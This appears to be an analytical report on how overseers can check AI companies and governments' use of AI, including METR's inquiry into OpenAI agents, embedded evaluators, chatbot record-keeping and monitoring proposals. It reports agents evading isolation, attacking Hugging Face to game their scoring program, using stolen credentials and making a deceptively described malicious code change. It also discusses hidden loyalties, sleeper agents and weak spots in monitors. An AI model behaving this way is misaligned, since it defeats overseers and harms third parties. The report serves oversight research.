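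The public cannot tell who is right about the dismissals, but employees who saw them have a reason to say less to evaluators. An employee who asked the company's internal model whether to report something would also be using a system the employer controls. Employees may therefore have better AI access than any other overseer but less freedom to use it against a leader.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

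METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can learn a lot when a company gives them access, but that the company can still withhold a lot. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, began work at OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice, so they spent six days there.

The extra visits gave METR much more evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out in its drafts that the data were incomplete, OpenAI searched more broadly and supplied another 1,196, some of them duplicates. To check the final set of about 1,300, METR picked 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the set covered the agents responsible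 for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

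| METR could examine | METR could not examine |
|---|---|
| Messages and files from the main message board | Message boards that agents had used during training since May |
| Transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning | How training had produced the behaviour |
| Nine OpenAI researchers' answers to its questions | The agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents | The research model behind about 95% of them |

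OpenAI set the dates, agreed to seven questions and ruled out all others, including whether its planned repairs would work. METR also could not check OpenAI's account of the incident, which it did not see before publication. The day before the agreement, METR had published its view of what a full inquiry should cover, including whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

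OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR admits that its staff knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and it published plenty that embarrassed OpenAI. But an auditor with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back.

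Future investigations also depend on companies disclosing incidents. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, believed the attack was unprecedented but said he could not be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily (The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

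Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own proposal for a federal law, published in June, would have evaluators rated and assigned to companies, so that no company could pick the most lenient one. It would also require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*), a requirement Accenture could not meet for Anthropic.

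METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to its *Featured Research* page. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to refuse a company's terms.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators could examine the evidence on the public's behalf. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk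 assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits.

This provides nearly the same data that Anthropic's risk staff have, but not everything Amodei has. A risk analyst may never see the chief executive's discussions with investors about when to release a model, or know what he has asked an AI system to plan.

METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted content. Days earlier, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open, so METR seems to have got better terms than the company first offered.

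Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report and needs approval to publish.

METR's earlier work suggests that it will criticise its hosts. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the sample and the questions were too weak to show much about the overall risk. But the review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and METR first published it in May, a month after Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview. Embedding should shorten that delay, because evaluators can start before a model is finished.

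### OpenAI's shorter engagements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
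| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These evaluators will have access that few outsiders have had, including to unreleased models and some of their training data. METR can set its own priorities within the selected run. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

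Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, the company limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four projects checks whether it follows its own safety commitments. METR had asked to study internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. All three researchers OpenAI fired in October have criticised the terms. Balesni says that before he left, he asked colleagues why OpenAI was still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer.

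OpenAI replies that it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no settled standards. The security concern is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models earlier in the year. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Short pilots are a sensible way to begin if longer ones follow, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a second, broader assessment in early 2027.

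Both companies can also end the arrangement, because no law requires them to keep an embedded evaluator. OpenAI doesn't need to expel one, since its engagements expire within months. An evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to be careful in the report on the first one.

### The accord, Illinois and the European Union

On 29 September the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". The accord calls for internal controls, a board committee and an independent external auditor or evaluator. If the board committee hired the evaluator and received its unedited findings, directors could get information that the chief executive did not control. But the accord is voluntary, and the company chooses whom to hire.

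Illinois will go further by requiring outside audits from 2028 under SB 315. How much an audit reveals depends on what the auditor has to check. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a similar duty in the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Auditors would check whether a company followed its own safety framework, so a company could pass by promising little. They would not check whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. Khan suggests that companies should file unredacted reports confidentially with a regulator, and that somebody should have the power to settle disputes over redactions. METR's right to complain publicly about a redaction is weaker, because Anthropic does not have to change anything in response.

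OpenAI's framework would also replace state laws with federal rules. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws before the federal system works, because there is still no agreed way to measure some of the risks the system would cover. If Congress did so before 2028, Illinois's audits might never begin.

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company doesn't choose the evaluator and can't end the inquiry by letting a contract expire. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. OpenAI could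 argue that the Act doesn't cover a research model it never meant to sell, which would leave the Commission with the least power over the models that give executives their largest advantage over their overseers.

Governments also need people and tools to use such powers. OpenAI's framework would require the Commerce Department's testing unit to evaluate models before release, but the unit could not block them, and a company could go ahead if the unit missed its deadline. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a release. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors, but she says the government currently lacks the model access, methods and specialist staff to run one.

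### Buying an adviser from the company under investigation

METR's investigators could not have read their evidence without AI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, each roughly three-quarters of an English word. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens, and more than thirty years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The credits were worth more than twice what House offices paid named AI suppliers in fifteen months.

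This made OpenAI both the subject of the investigation and the supplier of the investigators' AI, and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Filters meant to prevent hacking interfered with the analysis until OpenAI switched them off for METR, a step METR called crucial to its work. OpenAI also provided a version of the model with fewer restrictions. An investigator on worse terms with the company might have been left with an AI that refused to discuss the evidence.

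The unrestricted model still made serious mistakes. It overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description, and the model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the case and suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous". METR found no sign that the model had lied to its investigators, but could not rule it out.

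Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted the model to go easy on its agents. But a model can do so without its supplier intending it, because the model may share the blind spots of the system it is investigating. The supplier may also keep a record of an overseer's questions, which can reveal what the overseer suspects. Congress faces the same difficulty, because most identified House spending on AI tools goes to OpenAI.

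The easiest remedy is to use several suppliers and compare their answers. This works for public documents, but METR would have needed OpenAI's permission to send the raw reasoning of OpenAI's agents to a competitor. Rival companies also have some interests in common. If a legislature asked three commercial models about a law that would burden all three suppliers, and all three models advised against it, that would be weak evidence that the law was bad.

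An overseer can keep its questions private by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model will lag behind the best commercial models and further behind the company's internal ones. The overseer also has to supply the hardware. On METR's last visit, OpenAI let METR process up to 400 million tokens a minute, far more than a small non-profit or a parliamentary office could expect from its own machines. Running the model privately also doesn't show the overseer what the developer trained into it.

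A public body could instead run a model for legislatures, courts and auditors, and decide how to train it and what to log. Training a frontier model could cost more than a billion dollars, so the body would more likely adapt an open-weight model and face the same lag. As with Parlex, a ministry that ran the system might see parliament's questions. A legislature would therefore want its own staff to run it, but few legislatures have the skills.

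Choosing one supplier over another would not tell overseers whether a model had a hidden loyalty. Forethought uses this term for cases where a model appears to serve its user or the law while secretly advancing the interests of whoever built it. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Forethought fears that a chief executive could direct AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models without anyone else knowing, and that each generation could then pass it on to its successor. Forethought wants independent auditors to examine the models, their training data and the code that trained them.

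Auditing a model for secret loyalties is difficult, particularly if the company's AI is much better than the auditor's. The auditor also needs access to the training code and data, and needs to know which loyalty to look for. Apollo's project at OpenAI comes closest to such an audit, because it will examine training data and look for models that hide their intentions. But Apollo is testing whether models might work against OpenAI, and a model secretly loyal to OpenAI's chief executive could pass that test.

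## Congressional inquiries, auditors and courts facing AI-assisted decisions

An overseer that cannot get an AI adviser as good as the leader's, or cannot trust the one it can buy, could try to see the leader's exchanges with AI systems. It could also insist that the leader get the overseer's consent before using certain systems. Two House Democrats tried to see such exchanges in October 2026, after a report that President Donald Trump had consulted a chatbot about Venezuela.

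### The letter about Trump and Grok

On 1 October, TIME magazine reported that Trump had spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, during an Oval Office meeting with Musk. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) attributes the account to an official who was present. Trump asked about his presidency, his legacy and how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly replied that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would celebrate. American forces captured Maduro in January, and large crowds celebrated, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026).

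Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump on 28 October, telling him to preserve every prompt that he and his White House staff had given a chatbot for official duties, along with the replies (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They objected that he had consulted an error-prone chatbot about a military operation without consulting Congress. They also warned that unsecured chatbots could leak secrets and that a chatbot's owner could bias its answers.

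Raskin and Garcia wanted a closed-door briefing by 11 November. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*, they asked whether the White House kept records of chats on commercial platforms, whether suppliers could read them or train models on them, and what stopped staff from entering classified information. They also asked the White House to describe Trump's own chatbot use, including in front of outsiders such as Musk. News reports of the letter mention no demand for the chat transcripts.

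| Claim in the letter or the reports behind it | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Trump questioned Grok for hours in December 2025 | An unnamed official who was in the room, in TIME |
| Grok predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate Maduro's fall | An unnamed official who was in the room, in TIME |
| American forces captured Maduro in January 2026 | Established |
| Grok's answer influenced the operation | No public evidence |
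| An AI error nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship | CNN's unnamed sources, with no link to Grok |
| Reliance on AI contributed to a strike on an Iranian school | Bloomberg's reporting, with no link to Grok |

The letter first asks whether Trump sought Grok's advice, but a page later treats it as fact that he did. Even if the official's account is accurate, Trump may already have been planning the operation when he asked how people would react to it. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

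Better AI would have done little for Congress here, because members did not know what the president was considering and so had no reason to ask about it. Grok is a commercial product, and unless Musk had brought a special version, any member could have asked it the same question that afternoon.

The deadline passed without a public answer. On 11 November the White House released a letter from its counsel, William Scharf, about the subpoenas Democrats planned to issue across the administration. He warned that using them to intimidate officials "may cross the line into blatant criminality", according to Yeni Şafak's *White House counsel warns incoming Oversight chair Garcia over ‘abusive’ subpoenas*. KSL's *The Latest* reports that Garcia replied that Trump appeared to have "something to hide". News reports through early December mention no briefing on chatbots.

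Scharf argued that the Democrats lacked the genuine legislative purpose that courts require of a congressional investigation, and quoted members who had compared subpoenas to "candy" and "Mardi Gras beads". A competent strategic adviser, human or AI, would have warned them against those jokes. The letter about chatbots has a stronger claim to a legislative purpose, since FedScoop reports that Raskin and Garcia wanted the briefing in time for their committees to consider legislation.

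Democrats can issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027, but administrations of both parties have maintained that Congress cannot compel senior White House aides to testify, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo.

### Whether a prompt is a presidential record

Raskin and Garcia base their claim on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property. It covers documentary material that the president or his close staff create or receive in activities related to his duties. A typed question about capturing a foreign leader and the reply to it both easily fit that description.

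The claim is less certain for the meeting TIME described. If Musk typed the questions on his own phone, the White House may never have had a copy, and its lawyers could argue that Trump had created nothing. Questions about Trump's legacy might also count as personal. These are probably good reasons for the letter to include questions about chatbot use in front of outsiders.

A more serious difficulty is that the administration considers the Act unconstitutional, as the Justice Department stated in an opinion of 1 April 2026. The White House counsel at the time issued a new records policy the next day. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records* (2026), staff no longer have to keep text messages unless they are the "sole record of official decision-making". If the White House applied the same test to chatbots, staff could delete a conversation about Maduro because the military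 order already recorded the decision, even though the order would not show what advice came before it.

Schiff (2026) and other senators asked the White House to confirm by 8 May that it would still obey the Act. A spokesperson said only that "important records will be preserved", Good Morning America reported. In October a White House official told Politico that the administration keeps every record the law requires. That assurance is weak because the administration thinks the main law is void. Historians have sued to defend the Act, and Members of Congress (2026), including Raskin and Garcia, filed a brief supporting the Act with a federal appeals court in August.

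Even a victory in court would not let Congress read the AI chats soon. The Presidential Records Act generally keeps a president's records closed to the public for five years after he leaves office, and he can restrict confidential advice for up to twelve. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the public might have to wait until 2034 or 2041. Until he leaves, a committee that wants the chats has to negotiate with the White House or issue a subpoena.

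A committee could instead subpoena xAI, which may have kept its own copy. Trump would probably sue, as he did in 2019 when a House committee demanded his financial records from his accountants. That dispute, *Trump v. Mazars*, ended in a settlement in 2022, after he had left office. Government contracts with AI companies often require the supplier to keep no data, as Forethought points out, so there may be nothing to subpoena for official accounts.

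### Logs as federal records

Forethought wants Congress to require comprehensive logging of government AI use and to make the logs federal records. A useful log would record the conversation, who asked and when, which version of the model answered, which files it opened and what actions it then took. The software would have to save each entry automatically to storage that the user cannot edit, since officials who choose what to save will tend to omit whatever embarrasses them.

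The National Archives tells agencies to keep AI prompts and results when they rely on them for a decision or official business, but each agency decides when a use counts as more than personal convenience, according to FedScoop. The Archives does follow up on complaints. Four days after Raskin alleged in November 2025 that a Justice Department official had used apps that delete messages automatically, it wrote to the department (NARA, 2025). But a follow-up cannot recover messages that the apps have already deleted.

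Classifying the logs as federal records would not cover the president. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026) explain that the Federal Records Act of 1950 covers agencies, while the Presidential Records Act covers the White House. Congress would have to amend both laws, and the administration would presumably reject the change to the Presidential Records Act on the same constitutional grounds on which it rejects the Act itself.

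Classification is an obstacle because the most worrying uses of AI, in the military and the intelligence services, are also the most secret. Congress already has committees that handle classified material, so secrecy justifies restricting who reads the logs of AI conversations and where, but not failing to keep them. The harder problem is that the executive usually decides what to classify, and could classify a conversation because it is embarrassing.

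Executive privilege is an awkward fit for chatbots because it exists partly to let aides speak frankly without worrying about publication, and a chatbot doesn't need that protection. But the president's questions can reveal options that he considered and rejected, and he has a reasonable interest in thinking them through in private. A judge could read a disputed log alone and release only the relevant parts, as happened with Nixon's tapes in 1974. Later presidents learned from that case not to make similar recordings.

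Leaders could also use systems that keep no log. In an earlier letter, Rep. Beyer's office cited a report that an employee of both SpaceX and DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting team in the government, had built a Grok-based assistant for DOGE staff and hosted it on his own website. In November 2026 Raskin asked five law enforcement bodies about their use of Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically (Boston 25 News' *The Latest*). Officials could evade a logging law just as easily, but an official who switched to a private chatbot would lose the version connected to the department's files, and with it much of the leader's advantage over an overseer.

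The last obstacle is the volume of logs. If each of the 103,000 agents that Defense Department staff built in spring 2026 wrote ten pages of log a day, they would produce more than a million pages daily. A hundred people each reading 300 pages a day would cover about 3% of them. Forethought replies that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can scan. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents supports this, though the model that read the transcripts for METR tended to accept the agents' version of events. Overseers would therefore still need AI to use the logs, but their AI could be much weaker than the leader's.

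### Automatic flags to courts and committees

Forethought also proposes software that alerts an oversight body when a government AI system behaves suspiciously. A second model would read the system's logs as they are written and send any worrying passage to a committee, or to a body like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security surveillance in secret.

Alerts that warn an oversight committee about misuse of AI are hard to design because misuse is rare. Suppose officials hold a million conversations with AI systems a day and ten involve serious misuse. If monitoring software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, the committee gets about 1,009 alerts a day, fewer than one in a hundred of them real. A second check that keeps 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones would leave about eight real and ten false, which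 two aides could read in a day. The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two copies of one company's model would probably miss the same misuse when it came with a harmless-looking explanation.

Classification is less of a problem here than with full logs, because the committee would see only a few passages. If the executive ran the software, it could still weaken the system by changing what counts as suspicious. A chair from the president's party might also ignore the alerts, so the alerts should go to the senior member of each party at the same time. A court would be less partisan, but American courts normally wait for somebody to bring a case, so Congress would have to create a procedure for a judge to act on an alert.

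Alerts work for clear violations, such as an agent searching a political opponent's tax records. They would do little against backsliding, because flagging every innocent-looking request would overwhelm the committee.

### The Government Accountability Office

An auditor can spend months on a question that a committee must settle in a week. The Government Accountability Office has a legal right to agency records and can sue an agency that refuses to provide them. It cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. The president or the budget director can also block a suit over records of some internal deliberations by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work.

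The Government Accountability Office has tried before to find out who was advising the White House. In 2002 its head, David Walker, sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of who had met with Cheney's energy task force. In *Walker v. Cheney* a federal judge ruled that Walker had no standing to sue, partly because he had suffered no injury of his own, and noted that no committee had subpoenaed the records. The office did not appeal. It would face the same difficulty if it demanded the White House's chatbot logs, unless a committee subpoenaed them or Congress gave the office an explicit right to them.

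The office has a better chance with the agencies. Their published inventory of AI uses lists each system's purpose but not what staff ask it. An auditor would also need the logs, the agency's standing instructions to the model, and a copy of the version it used. The auditor could then ask the system the original question again and see whether the answer changes when an inconvenient document that was left out is included. Suppliers replace their models every few months, so agencies would have to arrange to keep old versions available.

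Random sampling would reduce the number of conversations an auditor has to read. If one conversation in a hundred broke the rules, a random sample of 300 would include at least one violation 95% of the time. If only one in 100,000 broke them, the auditor would need a sample of about 300,000 for the same chance of finding one. Sampling can therefore show that a department routinely misuses its AI, but it would almost certainly miss a single conversation about capturing a foreign president.

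Forethought wants the office to have more capacity to audit AI in national security. The office has just over a hundred technology staff, roughly one for every 36 uses in the inventory, and they also work on other subjects. More staff would let it audit more uses, but easing the limits on foreign intelligence records would require a change in the law. Audits also come after the event, too late to prevent an irreversible operation or arrest.

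### Approval before deployment

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe, who writes for the legal research institute LawAI, proposes that Congress approve the riskiest AI systems before the executive uses them. Like Forethought, he worries that obedient AI could replace officials who might refuse unlawful orders. He adds that a few such systems might do the work of whole departments, and he argues that their design could matter as much as the choice of department heads, which the Senate already votes on.

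The proposal has four steps:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home.
2. A law bans AI from these uses by default, with exceptions for testing and for classes of system that pose little danger, possibly including narrow, single-purpose AI.
3. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal for each new system, covering the model, its safeguards, its test results, who may use it and which later changes need no new vote.
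4. Congress negotiates changes and passes an ordinary bill that permits that one system.

Employees who knowingly broke the ban, and suppliers who knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe prefers such a ban to relying on detailed rules because Congress cannot foresee every design choice, and a clever AI system that obeys the law will still find the gaps in it. Judging one system is also easier than writing rules for all of them. An ordinary bill avoids a constitutional problem as well, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision on its own.

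O'Keefe's default ban would reverse who benefits from delay. At present, an agency can start using a system while Congress argues about it. Under the ban, the agency would have to wait, and the president would be the one who needed to get a bill past several veto points. Executive privilege would also be less useful to a president, because Congress could refuse permission until it had the information it wanted. For classified systems, O'Keefe would rely on cleared staff and secure computers inside Congress.

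One objection to stronger congressional oversight is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI, so it might block useful systems for bad reasons. O'Keefe thinks the concern is reasonable but cannot see how automating the executive branch could go well without stronger oversight. He would limit the damage by exempting many agencies. He also proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staff and some shared experts. Unlike the Congressional Budget Office, it could advise the opposition separately on a proposed system.

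AI models also improve so fast that a system could be out of date by the time Congress approved it. O'Keefe suggests approving certain kinds of modification in advance, such as security fixes, but Congress might want to examine a switch to a much stronger model. The scheme would also need a law, which the president could veto. Its best chance may be the defence and intelligence bills, which Forethought points out have to pass every year.

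The proposal would not have covered Trump's reported questions to Grok, since advice on a foreign operation is not among O'Keefe's examples. It restricts the systems a leader would use to carry out a plan, not the advice. That may be the better use of a legislature's limited power, since an adviser is much less dangerous when no person or system will obey its user.

### Courts and the parties' records

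A court needs less strategic advice than a legislature. A committee has to decide what to investigate, whom to call, when to force a vote and what to trade for it, while the other side reacts. Judges don't choose their cases, and the lawyers on each side point out the weaknesses in the other's argument. A judge with ordinary legal research tools can rule against a government that has the best AI model, as long as the opposing lawyers are competent and the court has the relevant documents.

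Courts depend on the parties' arguments and on the record that the agency compiles, and the use of AI can make both less reliable. A small charity that challenges a ministry may have much weaker AI than the ministry's lawyers, so the judge may hear a weaker case from the charity. If officials asked an AI system for the strongest justification of a decision they had already made, the record may contain only that justification. The judge would need to see the prompt to know that the justification was written after the decision.

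Judges' use of AI has led to some errors in court rulings. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The state's lawyers pointed out that his order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law, and he replaced it. Wingate later told Senator Chuck Grassley that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity in drafting the original order. Another federal judge, Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that contained errors after an intern had used ChatGPT.

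In both cases the parties' lawyers caught the mistakes quickly. But the Mississippi order checked a government's power, and the error gave that government an easy way to discredit the order. The federal judiciary's interim guidance, also from July 2025, allows judges and staff to use AI but cautions against delegating the core work of deciding cases to it. The experiment with Pakistani judges suggests that training would also help.

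Caputo proposes three changes to the law so that courts could review decisions that agencies make with AI:

- A "Model and System Dossier" would go into the record and document each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions.
- A rule on model changes would say when an update alters a system so much that the agency has to go through a new public procedure.
- Under "deference to audit", judges would defer to an agency that had properly tested its AI against set standards, and would no longer defer simply because the agency was expert.

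Suppose an agency uses one system to decide 50,000 benefit claims. A judge hearing one claim could check the audit of the system and then that claimant's file, and the next judge could use the same audit. The work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. Caputo thinks agencies and courts could build a basic version of this with current tools, though each use would need its own testing. He also hopes, more speculatively, that better ways of verifying AI systems will eventually let courts check whether a decision was made for lawful reasons, which they can seldom do with human officials.

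The weak point of Caputo's standard is that agencies audit their own systems. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, so an official who approves a damaging audit may work for someone the president can dismiss at will. Judges could give more weight to audits by the Government Accountability Office or outside evaluators, but there would be far fewer of them.

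Caputo's framework also does not cover the president. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency under the statute that lets courts review agency decisions, so his conversations with a chatbot would need no dossier. Strategic advice probably matters most in decisions about appointments, negotiations and military operations, and courts can review few of those decisions on a full record.

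### Attention and the will to oversee

Caputo's hope that courts and legislators could question large records with little effort depends on AI making attention less scarce. A general-purpose model can translate a technical file into plain language, list the assumptions behind its conclusion, and answer a judge's or legislator's questions about it. A committee aide who could once read one agency justification a week might test twenty with its help.

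But AI cannot make overseers want to investigate. Caputo is unsure whether political conditions will allow his proposals, and O'Keefe concedes that his new office is "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber". A legislator may prefer not to know what a president of their own party asked a chatbot, and AI's help with reading makes no difference if they never open the file. An administration can also use the same models to search years of its critics' statements for remarks like the one about Mardi Gras beads.

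Another option is to give the right to inspect AI logs to people who already want to see them. Members of the opposition usually do, but in the House they can't compel anything until they win a majority. Germany's constitution requires its parliament to set up a committee of inquiry when a quarter of its members demand one. A similar rule for AI logs could let a committee's senior minority member open a sealed log, perhaps with a judge's approval to prevent harassment. Raskin and Garcia could then have asked a judge for the Grok conversations in October, without waiting for an election.
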